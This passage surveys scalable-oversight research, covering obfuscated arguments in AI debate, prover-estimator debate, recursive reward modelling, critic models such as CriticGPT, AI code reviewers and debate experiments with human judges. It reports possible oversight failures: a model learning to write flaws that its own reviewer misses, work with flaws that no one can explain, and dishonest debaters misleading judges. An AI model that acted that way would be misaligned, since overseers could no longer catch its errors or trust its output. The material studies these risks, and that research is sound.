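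The flaw is hard to find because it is rare, whereas spot checks soon expose an argument with many false steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or if overturning it would take many errors. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### Why equal speed does not help

Suppose the question is whether any string of n zeros and ones meets a certain condition. Both debaters have good reason to believe that one such string exists, but neither knows what it is. Alice says there is none. She claims that no string beginning with 0 works and that no string beginning with 1 works. When Bob challenges one of these claims, she splits it by the next digit. She makes two short claims in each of n rounds, so her work grows only polynomially with n. If the condition gives no clue to where the string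 is, Bob may have to search all 2^n strings to know which claims to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A debater who insists that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains one. The opponent can refute this only by finding a factor, which nobody has publicly done. Barnes and Christiano offer the case only as an illustration. An honest debater might explain to the judge that a number can be easy to test for primality but hard to factor, so the failure to find a factor proves little. In their physics arguments, an honest debater had no such explanation to give.

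Making both debaters 1,024 times faster doesn't solve Bob's problem. He can search 1,024 times as many strings, which covers ten more digits, but Alice can cancel that by adding ten more rounds. Running 1,024 copies of Bob has the same effect. Extra computing therefore helps when the argument is small enough to search, as with the bank's 100 subclaims, but soon stops helping as arguments grow.

The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE avoids this difficulty because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. Proofs in this class must be short enough to write out in full, so the debaters could write out their whole arguments and let a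 model trained to imitate a human checker read them. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation in much the same way, by requiring a complete transcript that people could check.

In the search and factoring examples, the obstacle is purely computational. The judge can follow every step, and enough people with enough time would find the flaw, although RSA-2048 has far more ranges to check than people could get through. The physics debates also involve a qualitative obstacle. Barnes rejected the Bernoulli argument because of what she knew about perpetual motion, but she couldn't tell from that which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are often in this position. Experts reach an answer quickly through concepts they trust from long experience, and those concepts may not help them find an error in an argument broken into small steps for a layperson. An AI system with concepts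 its judge lacks could know that an argument is wrong and have no way to show it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol in 2025. A revision in July 2026, with three more authors, corrected an error in its main theorem. The corrected protocol works as follows:

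1. Alice, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the *estimator*, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance of each combination of true and false ones.
4. A trusted random draw picks one of those combinations. Alice gains if the combination implies an answer that differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
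5. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it is now the one under challenge, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first probability.

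In the bank's case, Bob can say that the change is certainly unsafe, that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true, and that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so her average gain is zero. She can't do better because she knows no more than Bob about where the error is.

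The theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. For each strategy, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than Alice and who limits her average payoff to the starting payment multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. An honest Alice can secure at least the full starting payment against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument meets a *stability* condition. If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

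"Moderately more" assumes that Alice uses few subclaims per step. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to arrange the bank's 100 subclaims in small nested groups. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Nobody could run that procedure in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

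### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small doubts about its subclaims cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of changing, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If exactly 17 are wrong and nobody knows which, each supporting study has a 26% chance of being wrong, while the claim has a 100% chance of being overturned. Dividing 100% by 26% gives a ρ of about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough to overturn the claim. Each supporting study then has a 2% chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 50. For the bank's 100 subclaims, ρ is 100.

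Stability protects an honest Alice. Suppose the bank's change is safe, and a dishonest Bob repeats that each subclaim is 99% likely and exactly one is false. He is wrong about the conclusion by 100 percentage points but about each subclaim by only one. If the debate has a single split and the designers have set ρ to 4, an honest Alice with a stable argument can get a payoff of at least 0.0625. In this debate she gets only 0.01. With the 66 studies, Bob would have to be wrong by about 26 points on at least one of them, and she could get 0.26.

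Setting ρ to 100 would let Alice's argument succeed, but her guaranteed payoff would shrink to 0.0001. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. At ρ = 100, the designers would again have to search the argument step by step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether true or false, and describe this as erring on the side of safety. As a result, a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, but some correct answers never get approved. For software, they suggest that the prover supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. They also suggest that future protocols might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

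No one knows how many real questions have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) said that a claim with enough independent evidence always has one, because a majority vote among the pieces of evidence cancels out scattered errors, but they used the definition of stability that the later revision corrected. The judge would also have to tell whether the evidence is independent, and ten studies that used the same faulty instrument may look like ten separate results.

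Barnes replied to their post that the formal work impressed her but that the protocol did not solve her original examples. It excludes arguments that need every step to be right, as her honest physics arguments often did. She thought her debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They probably would for a proof that a primality test works, but they would not for the list of ranges that supposedly contain no factor.

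Irving agreed with her assessment. He added that the debate experiments since 2018 had mostly been too weak to detect obfuscation at all.

### A limit on any such protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

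If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims are false, so Bob picks a false one about a quarter of the time. With d levels, he catches her at least once in every ρ^d debates on average, or once in 1,024 for ρ = 4 and five levels. A full search of five levels with 99 subclaims each would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate their probabilities.

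The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but with stronger guarantees. The older protocol ensures honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Under the new one, honesty is the best strategy on each question whatever the opponent does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

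They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions, because the number of questions has to grow in proportion to ρ^d. For the bank's argument, a checker that is right nine times in ten must put at least 80 of the 100 subclaims to people. Li and colleagues see two possible ways round this limit. A protocol might use some regularity in human judgement, although they doubt that methods like Shamir's can be adapted to human raters. Or it might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

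Prover-estimator debate relies on the two debaters being well matched. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models. A stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against. The bank therefore couldn't rely on the theorem if it used an older, trusted model to challenge a much more capable new one.

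### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first training experiment with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, very small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned from those verdicts after every batch of debates, and the prover after every fifth batch.

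Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point and mostly received negative rewards. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and showed no clear improvement.

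Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, rather than to the size of the models. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every model they trained was small and learned from noisy verdicts. They also trained the estimator to match the verdicts directly instead of giving it the payoffs in the theorem. They say their results do not refute the theory. They did not measure obfuscation, since the debates were too shallow for long hidden flaws and the models failed to learn even without an opponent trying to hide one.

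## Recursive reward modelling on book summaries and code

Recursive reward modelling has a longer practical record than training by debate. OpenAI researchers tried a version of it for summarizing novels in 2021 and then trained critic models to find bugs in code. Similar AI reviewers now check nearly every code change at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. This can fail for a bare yes or no, which may take as much work to check as to find, but they expect an explanation to be easier to check than to write. When results are too long or too technical for people to judge alone, they propose training a series of agents:

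1. People rate a first agent, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided, such as summarising data or looking up background. A₁ trains on those ratings.
2. A₁ helps people judge a second agent, A₂, which does a harder task. A₂ trains on the assisted ratings.
3. A₂ helps people judge A₃, and so on.

In Leike's simplest example, A₂ proposes a plan and A₁ names its largest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then rates the plan accordingly. Suppose A₂ proposes moving the bank's accounts to a new database over a weekend, and A₁ objects that standing orders due on Sunday would go out twice. The person can check that claim without working through the rest of the plan. A₁ earns a reward for finding a real weakness, and A₂ earns one for a plan in which A₁ can't find a real weakness.

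If the verdict is pass or fail, this has the same structure as a two-turn debate, in which a claim must survive every objection (∃x ∀y). Each additional agent adds a turn. In practice, people can also give partial credit.

Recursive reward modelling divides the evaluation among assistants, but one agent still does the whole task. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a fantasy novel and assistants that help evaluate it by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, following the characters' development and assessing the prose. Each assistant has a much easier job than the novelist. The novelist can use an idea that runs through the whole book, but the raters will reward the idea only if an assistant points it out.

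The list of checks also has to be complete. If nobody assesses the pacing, nothing in training stops the novel from becoming too slow while its ratings rise. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent draw up the list and another look for gaps. They do not settle whether mistakes in A₁ lead to larger mistakes in A₂. If training can keep errors from growing, people can trust each agent because they trust the one before it, as in a proof by induction.

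### A novel in 200 pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word pieces) at a time. Human raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to write a summary.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarised each group. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the book. At each stage, the model's input also included as many earlier summaries as would fit.

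Raters wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of summaries from the model, and a reward model was trained on the comparisons. At the later stages they read joined summaries instead of the book, so each of their tasks took 10 to 15 minutes. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have taken more than 50 times as long per example. The lower-level summaries therefore assisted the raters, as in recursive reward modelling, but they were also the model's only input at those stages. Wu and colleagues had split up the summarization as well as its evaluation, so the model never read a whole book at once.

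They tested it on 40 popular books from 2020, published too late to be in its training data. Two people read each book and rated the summaries. The best model scored six out of seven on just over 5% of its summaries and five on just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Whole-book scores were also lower than those for any single stage, because mistakes carried over from one stage to the next.

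Training on the higher stages helped less than the scheme suggests. A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first joined summary, did about as well as one trained on every stage. The experiment shows that people can supervise work they don't have time to read, but gives little evidence that repeated rounds of assisted rating improve that work.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". The raters at the next stage could not catch the error because they judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised. Wu and colleagues say it would have been better to let raters consult the book.

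Other failures are harder to repair. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end. Love or resentment may build through signs too slight for any passage summary to mention. Suppose 40 of the 200 passages each contain one cold remark between two sisters. The remark is never among the most important facts in its passage, so all 40 summaries can be accurate while the summary of the whole book leaves out the book's main theme.

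Splitting material into parts works well when the only difficulty is its length. A longer book has more passages, but they are no harder to judge, and many people can rate them at once. A rater who doubts a fact can trace it down through the summaries to the original page. But this approach depends on each important point being recognizable as important within a single part. A bank's software could contain 200 modules that each read a balance and then update it. Each module would look routine, but the software could still lose a payment when two of them update the same balance at the same time.

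Current models can read a novel in one go, so they no longer need it split into sections, but human raters still do. Bostrom expected quality superintelligence to matter most for problems whose parts depend on one another too heavily to verify piece by piece. Raters face this kind of problem when they have to judge an insight about the whole book that no single section contains.

### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

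A critic is the simplest kind of assistant. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models both to summarise what a text said about a topic and to point out flaws in such summaries. Human raters then looked for flaws, with no time limit, either unaided or with eight critiques from the best model.

Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques. When a person had planted a flaw in a summary to mislead readers, assisted raters found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The person who had written the misleading summary judged about the same share of the raters' criticisms to be valid, 71% with assistance and 73% without, so the raters weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

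The critiques helped raters find more flaws but did not save time. In an early trial, raters spent 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they had eight critiques or none, but found 1.31 flaws with eight and 0.74 with none. With four, they found 1.06 and were perhaps slightly faster. The critiques mostly made up for lapses of attention, since the raters could have seen these flaws for themselves. The summaries were easy to check, and the model had learned by imitating human critiques, so it was unlikely to raise a point that no rater would have thought of.

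Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One method used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, after a person had judged whether they were valid and how serious the flaws were. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates contain information missing from its critiques. Saunders and colleagues call this difference in answer quality the discriminator-critique gap. It is a *detection-explanation gap*, the difference between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain to a person.

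On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also got better at detecting flaws. A logic puzzle also showed a positive gap, but the gap was reversed on addition and reading-comprehension questions, probably because the critique method had a perfect checker to weed out false criticisms. Part of the gap on summaries may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. For example, the model might recognise a careless writer's style and lower its estimate without having found a mistake.

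The gap matters most when the AI has a qualitative advantage. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that the bank's third system has produced a faulty change, but can't give a reason that an engineer could test. Barnes was in a similar position when she knew that the Bernoulli argument was wrong but could not find the false step. The bank can act on the estimate or ignore it, but can't check it. It could compare the model's past estimates with faults found later, but this would only show how well the model detects faults that people eventually find.

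Training can encourage flaws that nobody can explain. If raters mark down only the flaws that someone can explain to them, a system is not penalised for the others and may learn to produce work that looks good but contains them. Training models for legibility, so that readers can follow their reasoning, might help, but only where the reader can understand the idea once it is explained clearly.

Explanations can also help where human labels fail. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. A model trained on human labels of safe and unsafe code would learn to call code with this hole safe. A critic rewarded for criticisms that people can verify might still find the hole, because an engineer could confirm it once shown where to look.

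### A critic for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which removed many easy cases. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model for CriticGPT.

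For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. On inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than the contractors did, and raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time.

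The natural bugs were generally easier to spot because the sample included only mistakes that a human rater had already caught. Contractors had written the inserted bugs. Every bug in the comparison was therefore one that some person understood, so the experiment could not measure whether a critic finds flaws that nobody would recognise.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors missed so many bugs. The most important is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find. More diligence would have helped with the first problem, and a reviewer who knew the library would have helped with the second.

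The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. A critique that made more claims was more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to report one that didn't exist. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they deleted its comments more often than they added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer nonexistent bugs, and more thorough than those of people working alone.

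A version of CriticGPT without its final search step, which picks the best of many draft critiques, also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. Most of this data wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers that had been called flawless. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. Still, the original raters had clearly passed many faulty answers, and a second rater without a critique would usually have passed them too.

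Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues trained a new system on the assisted ratings to test whether it was better. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic might replace scattered human errors with consistent biases of its own. Their code samples were also short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines, which would resemble resentment building slowly over a novel.

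### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than the original work, a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), with 32 graduates and sets of 64 exam questions. A first-level critic read two people's answers and gave a verdict on the question. A second-level critic also read two of these critiques, and a third-level critic read two second-level critiques.

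On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes. But a third-level verdict takes the work of roughly seven people, and a majority vote among seven ordinary answers was right 86% of the time. A vote among second-level critics with the same total effort reached 91%, fewer than two questions in 64 behind the third level. On three of the five subjects, second-level critics beat an equal-effort vote among first-level critics by less than one question in 64, or not at all. Much of the benefit apparently came from having several attempts to compare.

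The graduates then judged answers and critiques from AI models on exams where the models usually outscored them. The results below are for Qwen2.5-72B, the larger of the two models.

| Accuracy | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| People answering alone | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Model answering alone | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| People judging the model's answers | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| People judging its critiques | 70.3% | 64.1% |
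| People judging its critiques of critiques | 65.6% | 71.9% |

People scored much higher with the model's help than without it, but they could have done that by copying its answers. The gain that matters for oversight is the one over the model's own accuracy, which was 5.5 points in mathematics and 1.6 in English when people judged its answers. Adding levels did not steadily improve accuracy, which fell from the second level to the third in three of the four combinations of subject and model. In English, judging took about a quarter less time than answering alone, but in mathematics it did not clearly save time.

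Wen and colleagues had removed questions that a model always got wrong, so people usually had some chance of seeing a correct answer. Having a correct answer to choose made a large difference in a later test without people. On hard questions, a critic built on Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it saw was right, but reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. These models are small by current standards, and Wen and colleagues conclude that they were poor at higher-level critique. But layers of critics built on the same model are also a weak defence against a mistake they all share.

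### AI reviewers at work

Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. AI agents have reversed this. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over a year at Meta, lines of code per change grew by 106% and monthly changes per developer grew by 51%, which implies about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

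Anthropic's code output per engineer tripled in a year. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's review system, in which a team of agents look for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. The agents found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is a much better record on false alarms than CriticGPT's, although busy engineers may not mark every comment they disagree with.

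In March 2026, people still had to approve each change. By October, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), the team was looking for the least human review time that would not lead to more incidents or reverted changes.

Faster code reviews don't necessarily shorten the queue. *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. They said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The survey can't show what would have happened without the tools, since teams with the most code to review may also be the keenest to adopt them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports another survey, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, in which 45% of respondents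 called review capacity the main bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

OpenAI's code reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which CriticGPT could not. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent and 53% for human-written code. They conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code, but the lower figure could also mean that its comments on that code are worse, or that people are less able to act on comments about code they didn't write.

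### Errors people would have missed

These systems catch some bugs that human reviewers would probably have missed. At Anthropic, one system caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they would not have caught it themselves. The fault was "obvious once pointed out", so the system had made up for a lapse of attention, as the critics of summaries did.

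Other findings are hard to confirm even when someone points to the right line. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described several occasions when a comment on her own code seemed wrong until an hour's work showed that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired also struggled to grade such comments, because they did not maintain the code. These are gains in catching errors as well as in speed, but the errors are still ones that humans can understand.

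Saunders and colleagues gave their raters no time limit, but the raters spent at most about ten minutes on each summary. None of these experiments can show which errors people would have missed however long they looked. Such errors would also be hard to detect with the usual measures, which count a comment as a success when an engineer accepts it or changes the code. An engineer who can't follow why a comment is right will probably ignore it or mark it as a false alarm.

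OpenAI's rule for when a comment is worthwhile has a similar effect. A comment's value is the chance that it is right times the effort it would save, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the effort a false alarm would waste. Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being right and would save 50 hours, and a false alarm takes up two. If checking takes one hour, the comment is worth 33.4 hours. If checking takes 100 hours because nobody on the team knows the idea, the value is −65.6, and a reviewer tuned to this rule should withhold the comment. The rule makes sense for a tool that engineers can switch off if its comments aren't worthwhile, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs. For the checks used in training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms.

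Errors can also get through when the writer and reviewer share a blind spot. OpenAI's code writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz warns that it might learn to write flawed code that its own reviews miss. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. At Anthropic, too, Claude reviews Claude's work. A programmer who writes as paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, checked 51 cases in which a different model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These cases come from one person's logs, but they suggest that a second model can catch errors that more rounds with the first would miss.

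paddo reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled its merged changes between June and September 2026, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Reverts, which Anthropic uses as its measure, also count only the faults that someone notices. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody has a complete picture of it in their head. That makes a fault spread across many harmless-looking changes especially hard for a person to notice.

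## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks the text

In the best-known debate experiments, the judge must answer a question about a story without being able to read it. Two debaters who have the full text argue for different answers. They may quote from the story, and software checks whether each quotation appears in it.

The stories come from QuALITY, the collection of reading-comprehension questions that Bowman and colleagues also used for their timed test. Researchers keep two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Most of the stories are old science fiction, which judges are unlikely to have read and cannot work out from general knowledge.

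In this design, the judge could usually learn what the debaters know by reading the text for half an hour, so the debaters' advantage is similar to being faster than the judge. The experiments test whether a debate can replace that reading.

### Short arguments that did not help

The first attempt let judges see the story but limited their time with it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

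The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. On about half the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the remaining questions. The extracts helped, but adding the arguments did not, and nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had decided to ignore the arguments.

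The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the better half of a pilot group, 16 judges, who had five minutes per judgement and could abstain. After reading arguments and rebuttals, the judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that rebuttals helped.

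### Student debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not give the judge the story. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 members of New York University's debating team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Consultants had twice the space and defended the right answer half the time.

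Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that nobody could do much better than 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Each judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and *t* was the number of extra rounds. A judge who reported 50% at the start scored −1. Human debates averaged −0.89 and human consultancies −1.24, so by this measure the average judge in a consultancy would have done better to ignore the consultant and report 50%. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

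The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the expert, and the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations, seldom answered its opponent's points and lied unconvincingly. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, and the participants changed over those months. This weakens the comparison, because the two sets of sessions differ in more than the number of experts.

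### AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that AI debaters could help judges answer more accurately. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. A quotation checker marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

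The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 test questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge, without access to the story.

| Judge's accuracy | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full text | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Human judges came close to the accuracy expected of people who had read the story. The estimate for readers comes from an earlier study whose questions were chosen less strictly, so the true gap may be somewhat larger. Pooling several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to 95–98%.

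Judges saved a modest amount of time by not reading the stories. They spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements across the whole project, or at least nine minutes each on average, which is perhaps a third of the time needed to read a story. The saving could be much larger with a longer text, but Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate works when the debaters must draw on far more evidence.

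### Why the later experiments succeeded

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked because they allowed more turns, let the judge ask questions, and kept the judge from skimming the story. Later results from Khan and colleagues cast doubt on the first two explanations. Their AI judges did best after only one or two rounds, and their human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished transcript.

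Hiding the story probably mattered more. In 2022, judges could search the story for keywords and were right about two thirds of the time without help, so arguments had less room to improve their accuracy. The experiments also made different comparisons, so their results can both be correct. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and well-chosen extracts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert.

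Insufficient training is a less convincing explanation for the earlier failure. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes the student project as intensive, with several hours of practice a week for months. But the online workers of 2022 also improved with practice, by about four percentage points whether or not they saw arguments. More practice might have made them better readers without making the arguments useful.

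Stronger debaters may explain why AI debate beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study but not in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study. However, debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, which used the same GPT-4 model as the 2023 study and did not choose among drafts. Better prompts may explain the different results, or the 2023 study's 163 AI sessions may have been too few to reveal an advantage for debate.

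Quotations helped in every year's experiments. In Khan and colleagues' study, an AI judge was most accurate when debaters could use only quotations, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when it saw arguments alone. This agrees with the 2022 result, in which extracts helped but the prose around them did not.

The opponent still matters, because consultants could use verified quotations too. A dishonest consultant quotes the passages that seem to support the wrong answer and leaves out the one that refutes it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Human judges had failed to draw out the key evidence in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. When judges got a debate wrong, 67% of the time it was because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

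### More persuasive debaters

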